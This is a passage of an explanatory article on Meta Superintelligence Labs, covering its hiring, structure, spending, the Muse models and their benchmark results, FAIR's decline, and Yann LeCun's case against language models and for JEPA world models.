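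That month Scale named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive from 10 August. The announcement by Scale AI (2026) quoted Wang, by then chairman of Scale's board, praising the choice.

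## What did Meta Superintelligence Labs set out to build, and what has it built?

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to employees on 30 June 2025, less than three weeks after the Scale AI deal. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. He called the company's vision "personal superintelligence for everyone".

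MSL took in the teams that built Meta's large models, the teams that put AI into its apps, and FAIR. Zuckerberg added a new lab for the next generation of models, which he expected "in the next year or so" (Shibu, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Wang would run all of it as Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, would lead MSL with him and take charge of AI products and applied research. Friedman had advised Meta for a year and was a longtime investor in Scale. Goldman thought Wang was a risky choice because he is not a computer scientist and Meta's many AI researchers might not accept him.

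### What "personal superintelligence" means

Press reports on the memo used the word superintelligence in different senses. Goldman used it for AI that vastly surpasses people in virtually every domain. Bloomberg, in *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025), used the much lower standard of systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans".

In July 2025, Zuckerberg explained his goals in a public letter and an Instagram video. He wrote of seeing "glimpses of AI systems improving themselves", but he promised an assistant that would help each person reach their own goals. He expected people to use it through glasses that "see what we see, hear what we hear", according to *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025).

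Goldman argued that this was an extension of Meta's existing advertising business. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Meta was more ambitious and wanted "the best and most powerful AI models, period". Meta's later wording fits Goldman's view better. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of MSL's first model, describes personal superintelligence as "an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere". An assistant could fit that description without surpassing people at anything, so it is hard to tell whether Meta has reached its goal. It is easier to compare Meta's models with its competitors'.

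Zuckerberg also wrote in his letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He did not rule out open models, but in the Llama years Meta's policy had been to publish the weights of its best models.

### Who came, and for how much

In the June memo, Zuckerberg named 11 new recruits, including Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI, Jack Rae and Pei Sun from Google DeepMind, and Joel Pobar, a software engineer from Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, another of the OpenAI recruits, became MSL's chief scientist in July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the hiring to someone "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began to revise its pay to keep people.

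Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in June that Meta was offering many of his researchers "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest". "The market's hot," he said. "It's not that hot." Neither man was neutral, since Altman was trying to keep his staff and Bosworth was talking to people who might have wondered why Meta paid them so much less.

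A signing bonus is money for joining, while a pay package also includes salary, later bonuses and shares. In August Goldman wrote that Meta had reportedly offered some researchers packages of more than $100 million, typically spread over several years. Over four years, $100 million comes to $25 million a year, and any part of it in shares would lose value if Meta's share price fell. Bosworth could therefore have been right about the bonuses even if the packages were real. All these figures come from press reports or a competitor, and Meta did not confirm any of them.

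The largest and best-known offer reported during the hiring campaign was to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years before he went to OpenAI and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that the offer was worth up to $1.5 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and an excellent performance by Meta's shares, and Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

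### The four groups

In August 2025 Wang told employees by email that he was dividing MSL into four groups. He acknowledged that reorganisations are disruptive, but wrote that this one would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term".

| Group | Task | Leader in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Trains Meta's most advanced models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus |
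| Products and Applied Research | Builds the Meta AI assistant and other AI features | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Runs the computing systems that training and research need | Aparna Ramani |

TBD stands for "to be determined", a placeholder name that Meta kept. Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, the team that had taken over Llama from the GenAI unit, and moved its members to other groups.

Meta's shares fell more than 2% on the day of the news, then recovered most of the loss. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told Goldman that the new team would need time to settle in before it could build competitive models.

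### Was MSL built around language models?

TBD Lab focused on large language models. Meta described the first model from the new organisation as the first of "a new series of large language models". Many of the people Zuckerberg recruited were already known for their work on such models: Bansal had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Rae on Google's Gemini. When Meta cut jobs in other parts of MSL in October 2025, it spared TBD Lab.

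Muse Spark can also take in images, use software tools and direct several copies of itself at once, according to Meta's technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark*. In a typical model of this kind, a separate network turns a picture into lists of numbers in the same form that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the picture and text together and predicts the words of its answer one piece at a time. Such a model can respond to pictures as well as text, but it still produces its answers by next-word prediction, the method LeCun objected to.

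Meta also built models for images and video. In June 2025, shortly before the memo, FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video. In August it released DINOv3, which turns images into descriptions that other programs can use. In November Meta released SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects in pictures and video. MSL also built Muse Image, an image generator. Language models were Meta's main priority, and its most expensive recruits worked on them, but MSL was a larger and more varied organisation than TBD Lab.

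### What Meta spends

Most of Meta's AI spending goes into data centres and their computers. Companies count these purchases as capital expenditure, which covers long-lasting assets but not salaries. Meta's capital expenditure was about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expects between $135 billion and $145 billion for 2026.

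Meta spent $34.9 billion on buildings and equipment in July to September 2026, the latest quarter available, compared with $19.4 billion a year before. That is more than twice what it paid for its stake in Scale. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) mentions a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States.

The totals cover more than MSL. Meta also uses its data centres to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and would have needed many of them without any plan for superintelligence. But the increase since 2024 is much too large to be explained by growth in the older business alone.

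Meta can still pay for this, though less comfortably than before. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% and costs rose 68%. About $10 billion of the costs came from a legal settlement over the safety of young users. Without it, costs would have risen about 36%, still faster than revenue. Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Zuckerberg said that Meta's investments "are paying off".

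### From Avocado to Muse

At the end of 2025 Meta was working on a language model code-named Avocado and an image and video model code-named Mango, and planned to release both in the first half of 2026. It released its first new language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April. Muse Image, which probably came from the work on Mango, followed in July, slightly later than planned.

Meta wrote that MSL had rebuilt its AI systems "from the ground up" in nine months. It had made Muse Spark small and fast to test its methods before training larger models. Meta immediately used the model to run the Meta AI app, where users could choose between quick answers and longer reasoning. Several copies of the model can also work on one task at the same time. To plan a family holiday in Florida, one can draft the itinerary while another compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for children's activities.

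| Model | Released in 2026 | Description | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | MSL's first model | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Better at coding and using computers | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Small model for personal computers | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | July or August | Appeared with Muse Code, a coding agent | Open since 15 October |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Stronger at coding and automation | Closed |
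| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October | Meta's most capable models | Closed |
| Muse Ember | By 9 November | Cheap model for large volumes of work | Closed |

Meta developed Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, code-named Watermelon, at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta promoted the models for long tasks. Their Active Memory feature stores facts about a user and retrieves them in later conversations, and Active Focus keeps the model working towards a goal when its first approach fails. Both features suit the personal assistant Zuckerberg had described. In September Meta had also launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails and shop online for people who give it permission.

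### Which models are open

Meta unveiled Muse Spark with closed weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta hoped to publish the weights of later versions. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

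He kept that promise in August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Its licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use it commercially, including Meta's competitors. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, explains that Meta trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark by a method called logit distillation. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next in a text. In distillation, the small model also receives the probability that the large one gave to every other word. After "The capital of France is", the large model might give "Paris" 90%, "a" 4% and "located" 2%. At each position in the text, training reduces the quantity

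Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the large model's probability for word *i* and q_i is the small model's. The sum is zero when they agree on every word. Each position now carries information about which other words would have been reasonable, so the small model learns more from the same text.

Glimmer also had to fit on a home computer. Thirty billion weights take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits, makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. At four bits per weight it needs 15 gigabytes.

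On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates that this is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that people could run it at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight the model needs 816 gigabytes, so it would fit, but few homes have two such machines. The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Many developers can use the model for free, but Meta limits commercial use.

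By the time Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and the two Wonder models, all three of which remained closed. Wang told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source", but would not say whether it would open the Wonder models. So far, Meta has published the weights of a small model and an older one, but not those of its best models.

Safety may be part of the reason, as Zuckerberg's letter suggested. Money probably is too, since Meta now sells access to its models, which it did not do with Llama. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that outside developers pay $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder and that Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. If Meta published the weights of Wonder Full, other companies could offer the same model for less.

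### How good the models are

Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard that Fortune (2026) checked in July. At the time, Zuckerberg was emphasising good performance "at very low cost".

In September Wang claimed much more for Muse Spark 1.3, rating it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saying he thought it could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that an independent test supported him. Artificial Analysis, the firm that had tested Llama 4, gave the model 62 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. However, this score was for the version running at the highest effort setting, which was in limited preview for Meta's partners. Unlike Llama 4's leaderboard entry, this version came with a clear public notice about who could use it.

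Muse Wonder Full also began well. It scored 56 on the index in mid-October, according to Chen, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53. (Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so only scores from the same version are comparable, and 56 in October was not a decline from 62 in September.)

Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that changed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less.

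The models had not changed, so the reason must lie in the tests. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. The firm dropped three tests, replaced or revised others, and added two, a coding test and one in which models carry out scientific research tasks. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen.

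The scores are consistent with Meta having tuned Wonder Full to the older, more public tests, as some readers will suspect after Llama 4, but they don't establish it. GPT-6 Astra leads both science tests, so it would have gained from the change even if nobody had tuned anything, and Meta had concentrated on assistants and office work. Wonder Full leads one component, a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf, with 33%, but that test counts for only 5% of the index and so contributes about 1.7 points.

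The ordinary Muse Wonder, which developers can pay to use in their programs through Meta's API, did less well. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) listed it at 44, at a cost of $6.95 per task. GPT-6 Astra had scored 57 for $6.24, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 55 for $1.27. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46.

Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.14 per task instead of $0.41. It beat Haiku on one coding test and lost on another. Its main weakness is knowledge. It answered 21% of factual questions correctly, against Haiku's 35%, mostly because it declined to answer 64%. For many uses declining is better than guessing, and Ember's rate of false answers was half of Haiku's.

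MSL has repaired much of the damage from Llama 4. Within about 16 months of the memo, Meta went from a model ranked 32nd on LMArena to models that independent testers place near the top. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in October. But in late October's tests, Meta still trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of its models came close to surpassing people at most intellectual tasks, let alone all.

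### Who has left, and who leads now

Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving. He had worked in TBD Lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse. He gave no public reason for leaving. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the GenAI unit and defended Llama 4, has also left Meta.

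Meta has also kept hiring. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined MSL from OpenAI in August 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Wang still headed MSL when it released the Wonder models in October.

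## What became of LeCun's lab and position in the new organisation?

FAIR became one of the four groups in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun stayed on as FAIR's chief scientist. By then FAIR had been losing people and influence for about three years. Its new job was to supply ideas for TBD Lab's language models, and LeCun now reported to the head of TBD Lab.

### FAIR before the superintelligence push

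In 2022 Meta placed FAIR inside Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. The first Llama model brought the lab back into favour in 2023, but more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication. The Information attributed many of the departures to a fight over computing power with another Meta team. Meta later abandoned that team's competing model. Two of the researchers who left founded Mistral AI, now one of Europe's best-known AI companies.

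When Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the product organisation in January 2024, a former leader of the lab took it as a "blow". Goldman interviewed seven former Meta employees in April 2025, and many of them described a slow decline. They told her that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams, which Meta would neither confirm nor deny. One researcher who left in 2021 remembered a lab where you could propose a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to your manager "and just do it". Former employees are more likely than others to be unhappy with a company, but Goldman also counted at least eight top researchers who had left in the previous year, which fits their account.

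Some former colleagues thought the change was reasonable. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019 and now runs Lightning AI, said researchers there had worked like professors, but with far more computing power and a lot of money. He called this a "honeymoon period" and thought it natural for a company to return to building products. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He believed a company that wants fundamental research should fund universities with no conditions and have its own researchers work closely with product teams.

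Meijer undervalues what Meta got from the lab. FAIR's work had helped Facebook recognise friends in photos and find extremist posts, and PyTorch became a standard tool for the field. However, most of these successes came from the years before ChatGPT, when Meta could wait for research to become useful.

### Pineau leaves and Fergus returns

On 1 April 2025 Joelle Pineau, who had run FAIR since 2023, announced that she would leave Meta on 30 May (Hemmadi, *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, 2025). She wrote in a post that it was time to make room for others (Associated Press, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach*, 2025). Although the GenAI unit had built Llama 4, people connected her announcement with the model because it was released four days later. Pineau told Goldman that she was still enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy and that the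 time was right for her personally.

Pineau's departure was a particular loss for LeCun. In a 2026 talk reported by French Tech Journal, he said that she had led FAIR's work on world models, which the lab called AMI, and that the project had the support of Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Pineau had also argued alongside him for publishing the weights of Llama 2. Meta called her "an important voice for open source" in a farewell statement quoted in Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure*.

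LeCun took charge of the lab temporarily, seven years after he had given up running it. He told Goldman that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it "a new beginning". He reasoned that the GenAI unit now took care of products, which left FAIR free to concentrate on AMI. Meta publicly agreed, writing that its "strategy and plans will not change" and that the lab would continue to focus on AMI. It added that FAIR's long-term research would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

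Meta soon chose Rob Fergus as FAIR's permanent head. He had spent six years at Facebook as a research scientist and then five at Google DeepMind as a research director, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. On 27 May the chief product officer, Chris Cox, divided Meta's other AI work between a products team and AGI Foundations, which took over Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that he left FAIR largely outside this structure. LeCun's idea of a separate lab for long-term work still seemed possible, but this structure lasted only five weeks.

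### A second chief scientist

When the Scale AI deal was first reported in June, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that it was unclear whether LeCun would "find himself marginalized". She pointed out that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. On 30 June Zuckerberg nevertheless put FAIR into an organisation named after that goal. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

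In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new group. Zhao had worked on the original ChatGPT and was a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, according to Wagner (2025) in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, but Zuckerberg presented the appointment as a formality, writing that Zhao "co-founded the new lab and has been our lead scientist from day one".

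A person familiar with the matter told Wagner that LeCun would continue as chief scientist of FAIR and report to Wang. The press went on calling him Meta's chief AI scientist until he left. LeCun therefore kept his title when Zhao was appointed, and he had no staff or budget to lose because he had managed neither for years. But he lost standing, because he had been the company's most senior AI scientist and Meta now had a chief scientist for all of MSL, who had made his name with language models. LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because of the appointment, according to a report in The Information cited in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

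### An "innovation engine" for TBD Lab

In the August 2025 email that set up the four groups, Wang also gave FAIR a new role. The lab would be "an innovation engine for MSL", according to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, and would feed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. Previously, a FAIR researcher who found a way to train a network on half the usual data would publish a paper, which a product team might or might not read. Now she would also take the method to TBD Lab, which could try it on Meta's next large model.

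The American Bazaar called this a more active role for FAIR, because the lab had previously passed on relatively little to Meta's product-focused AI teams. Fergus would run the lab day to day and LeCun would head its long-term research, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. Some of FAIR's more applied teams moved to the product side, including the Segment Anything team, which later released SAM 3.

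Meta had good business reasons for the changes. It was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI and had just released a disappointing model, while a lab of about 1,000 people was doing research that its product teams mostly ignored. LeCun made a similar complaint after he left, telling MIT Technology Review that FAIR had been extremely successful at research but that Meta had been less successful at turning the results into technology and products. Wang's plan was at least an attempt to fix this, and it could let FAIR's researchers see their ideas tested at a larger scale than FAIR could manage alone.

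LeCun's own programme stood to gain less from the plan. A better training method can go straight into the next language model, but a world model that learns from video is a different kind of system whose benefits may be many years away. If Meta judged FAIR by its contributions to TBD Lab, work on world models would tend to look like a poor use of people and computers.

LeCun thought this was already happening. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview published on 15 December, he said Meta was pushing FAIR towards shorter projects, fewer publications and help with language models. He gave a similar account in 2026, saying that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab as a bridge between FAIR and the Llama organisation, but that the lab was then pulled into the latter's short-term goals. Wang's email confirms that FAIR was supposed to help TBD Lab train language models. Sherwood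 News also summarised a report that Meta was pressing FAIR over the direction of its work. Of LeCun's claims, Meta disputed the one about publications.

### Did Meta restrict publication?

In autumn 2025, FAIR's researchers learned that their work would need an additional review before publication, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder's summary of the report mentions six such people. Some employees felt that the stricter review limited their scientific freedom. According to heise's *FAIR*, which cites the same report, Meta added the review because it wanted researchers to put more effort into products and less into publishing, which could also benefit other companies.

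A Meta spokesperson replied that research was one of the main pillars of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The spokesperson was denying a ban, which is not quite what Huang and Weinberg had reported. A company can add a review without rejecting any papers. The review could still delay a paper until after a competitor's had appeared, or lead researchers to avoid subjects they expected to cause trouble. French Tech Journal reports that LeCun later described "talk of restricting publications", which is also weaker than a ban. There is good evidence that Meta made publishing harder, but no good evidence that it stopped FAIR from publishing particular work.

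FAIR's new job gave Meta reason to be somewhat more cautious about publishing. LeCun himself accepts that there is less reason to publish work that is close to a product, and a method that TBD Lab planned to use in its next model was much closer to a product than most of FAIR's earlier work. But he had joined Facebook on condition that the lab would be open, so even a mild restriction on publishing would probably bother him more than it would have bothered someone hired from OpenAI, which publishes much less.

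### The October job cuts

On 22 October 2025 Meta told employees it was cutting about 600 jobs in MSL, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, where many of the expensive new recruits worked, lost nobody and continued to hire. Meta encouraged those who lost their jobs to apply for other roles at the company, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

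Wang presented the cuts as a way to move faster. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have "more scope and impact". Fortune (2025) noted that the cuts did not mean Meta was giving up on its AI spending. Wang's reason is plausible for an organisation Meta had assembled from several older ones, probably with some duplication. It explains less well why FAIR was among the units to shrink, since a long-term research lab has fewer urgent decisions to make than a product team. There may have been little to cut at TBD Lab, which Wang had called "a small team", but Meta was also plainly protecting the work it cared about most.

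FAIR, which had around 1,000 employees in the spring, survived, but it shared the 600 job cuts with two other units. Some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025).

The cuts also started an argument about who was to blame for Llama. One online commentator wrote that the laid-off teams deserved it because they had failed to build a good open reasoning model from Llama 3, something DeepSeek had managed. Yuandong Tian, a FAIR researcher who lost his job, replied that Meta had discarded him after he had done the dirty work, according to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*. The accusation was unfair to FAIR as a whole, since the GenAI unit had built both Llama 3 and Llama 4.

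### The robotics group

Meta also closed FAIR's robotics group, a decision LeCun called a strategic mistake in an interview with MIT Technology Review. His research aims at systems that can predict the consequences of their actions, and robots are an obvious place to test and eventually use them. He argued in the interview that nobody yet knows how to make robots intelligent enough to be useful, and that companies that show them dancing or doing kung fu have planned every movement in advance. If he is right, Meta gave up a chance to work on an important unsolved problem. But a robotics group could do little for Meta's assistant in the next year or two, which probably made it easy to cut.

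LeCun did not have the power to save the group. He reminded the interviewer that he was not FAIR's director, and added that people make such decisions rationally and that there was no reason to be upset. His lack of power was partly the result of his own choice to give up the directorship in 2018. He said he had rather hated being a director, was not good at managing people's careers, and saw himself as a scientist with a vision. He could influence the lab without running it while Zuckerberg listened to him, but once Meta's leaders had other priorities, he had no formal authority to protect it.

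### LeCun and Wang

LeCun criticised Wang in a Financial Times interview published in early January 2026, after he had left Meta. The headline of Small (2026), *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, quotes two of his words, but the fuller quotation in The Decoder is a little kinder. "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know," LeCun said of Wang. But he objected that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", and did not know what would attract researchers or drive them away.

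Asked about working under Wang, LeCun replied, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He meant that Wang had not directed his work. Nothing in the reports contradicts this, and LeCun seems to have remained free to choose his own research until he left. But Wang decided what FAIR was for and announced the job cuts, so LeCun could still have lost colleagues he needed, either to other projects or because they had left.

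LeCun had also had a boss from outside research before, since Cox ran Meta's products. But Cox did not lead a lab that competed with FAIR for people and computers. Wang ran TBD Lab as well as MSL, and his main task was to make the kind of model LeCun considered a dead end for superintelligence. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) treats the quarrel as more a disagreement about the future of AI than a personal one. LeCun suspected that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", wanted him to stop calling such models a dead end in public, though the "perhaps" suggests that Wang never asked him to.

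The Decoder's report contains no reply from Wang or Meta. Zuckerberg had called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" in the June memo, as Goldman reported. MSL's later language models are better evidence of Wang's ability. They did well in independent tests, so his lack of research experience did not prevent him from leading a successful effort to build them. But LeCun's criticism was mainly about keeping a long-term research lab together, which is a different job from building competitive models quickly.

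## Why did LeCun think language models were the wrong path, and what did he propose?

LeCun thought language models were useful products that could support an industry, but he did not expect them to become as intelligent as people, or even to understand the world as well as cats. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said they lacked, or had only in a primitive form, an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He blamed how they generate text and the data they learn from, and he proposed a different kind of system that would learn from video and plan its actions.

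### Do errors build up?

LeCun argued that each token a language model writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and that the model then carries on from its mistake. If each token goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a text of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If e = 0.01, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. At 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, the chance falls to 0.004%.

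LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong in those answers, but makes no mistakes in the rest. It gets 1% of its tokens wrong on average, but 90% of its answers are perfect, however long they are.

The formula also treats every error as final, although a model can go back and fix a mistake, or a separate program can catch it. Suppose the model with e = 0.01 has a perfect checker. If the checker tests only complete answers of 1,000 tokens and the model starts over after each failure, it will write about 23 million tokens on average to produce a correct answer. If the checker tests every 100 tokens and the model rewrites only the piece that failed, the average drops to about 2,700. Real checks miss some errors, but a coding agent that runs tests as it goes benefits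 in much the same way.

The error rate e can also fall as models improve. A model that makes errors a tenth as often can write a text about ten times as long with the same chance of getting it right.

Fridman asked whether a model that strayed from the truth would return to it, since the truth is well represented in the training data. LeCun thought it would not. He said developers can train a model to give good answers to perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are far too varied to cover. People had broken models by replacing a few words of an English question with words from another language, or by adding a string of random characters. In his later conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that covering more and more questions this way gets "ridiculously expensive". This is a better argument than the formula, because it gives a reason why e might stay high on unfamiliar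 questions. But handling unfamiliar questions is a problem for any system that learns from examples, including the ones LeCun builds.

### How much can a model learn from text?

LeCun likes to compare how much data a language model reads with how much a small child sees. A large model might train on 30 trillion tokens, or about 10^14 bytes at three bytes per token. He estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need around half a million years to get through that much text. If the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second to the brain, a child receives the same amount of data in about 14,000 hours, which is less than the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake.

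These numbers are rough. In the 2024 interview, LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that the model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. With the newer figures, the two amounts are about equal. That still supports his argument, because the child has learned many things about the physical world that the model has not.

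Fridman made the usual objection that text is already compressed. People write down what they think is worth saying, while what they see changes little from one moment to the next. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as 2.4 billion tokens of text and learns almost nothing.

LeCun replied that learning systems need redundancy. Both language models and his own systems use self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels by predicting hidden parts of the data from the parts it can see. If those parts were unrelated, the network could not predict one from another and would learn nothing. He is right that redundant data can teach a lot. But if a byte of video and a byte of text carry such different amounts of knowledge, his original comparison of byte counts cannot show which source teaches more.

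His better argument is that people leave basic knowledge about the physical world out of their writing. Babies learn that unsupported objects fall and that a hard push moves a bottle further than a light one, and since everyone knows these things, hardly anyone writes them down. Fridman thought a model could still infer them from enough jokes about knocked-over cups. LeCun doubted that the text contained the information. He pointed out that language models could pass the bar exam, but no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher after seeing it done once. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that chess and calculus are easier for computers than things people do without thinking.

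### Why LeCun gave up predicting pixels

LeCun uses "planning" to mean imagining several possible actions, predicting what each would lead to, and choosing the one with the best result. He accepts that a language model can write a plan for getting from New York to Paris, because its training text contains many such plans. But he does not think it can work out how to stand up from a chair, because nobody writes down each muscle movement. He argues that this requires a world model, which can predict the effect of each action.

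LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR spent about ten years trying to build a world model by training networks to predict the next frames of a video, just as a language model predicts the next token. By his account, they failed completely. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but there are far too many possible video frames to do the same, and LeCun knows of no other useful way to represent the probabilities. If a camera pans across a room, you can predict that there will be more wall and perhaps a couch, but not the texture of the carpet. A network trained to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details like this.

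Scientists avoid the problem by describing things at a coarser level. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, without the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun wanted a network that would learn such descriptions itself.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the data instead of the data. Suppose the training program takes a short video, y, and hides parts of it to make an incomplete copy, x. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, called its representation. A second encoder, usually a close copy of the first, does the same for y. A third network, the predictor, then tries to work out the representation of y from the representation of x. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the prediction and the real thing:

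D = ‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖.

If x is the start of a video and y is what follows, the system learns to predict what happens next. If the predictor also receives the action someone took in between, it becomes a world model that can be used for planning.

The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can drop details that the predictor can't predict. For example, it can record that the leaves on a tree are moving in the wind without recording where each one is.

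But the encoder can also drop everything. If it turns every video into the same list of numbers, the predictor only has to repeat that list, and D is zero. Training cannot improve on zero, so it stops with a useless representation. Researchers call this collapse. Collapse can also be partial. The list might have room for 64 independent numbers, but the encoder uses only a few of them and the rest follow from those.

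### Keeping the encoder from collapsing

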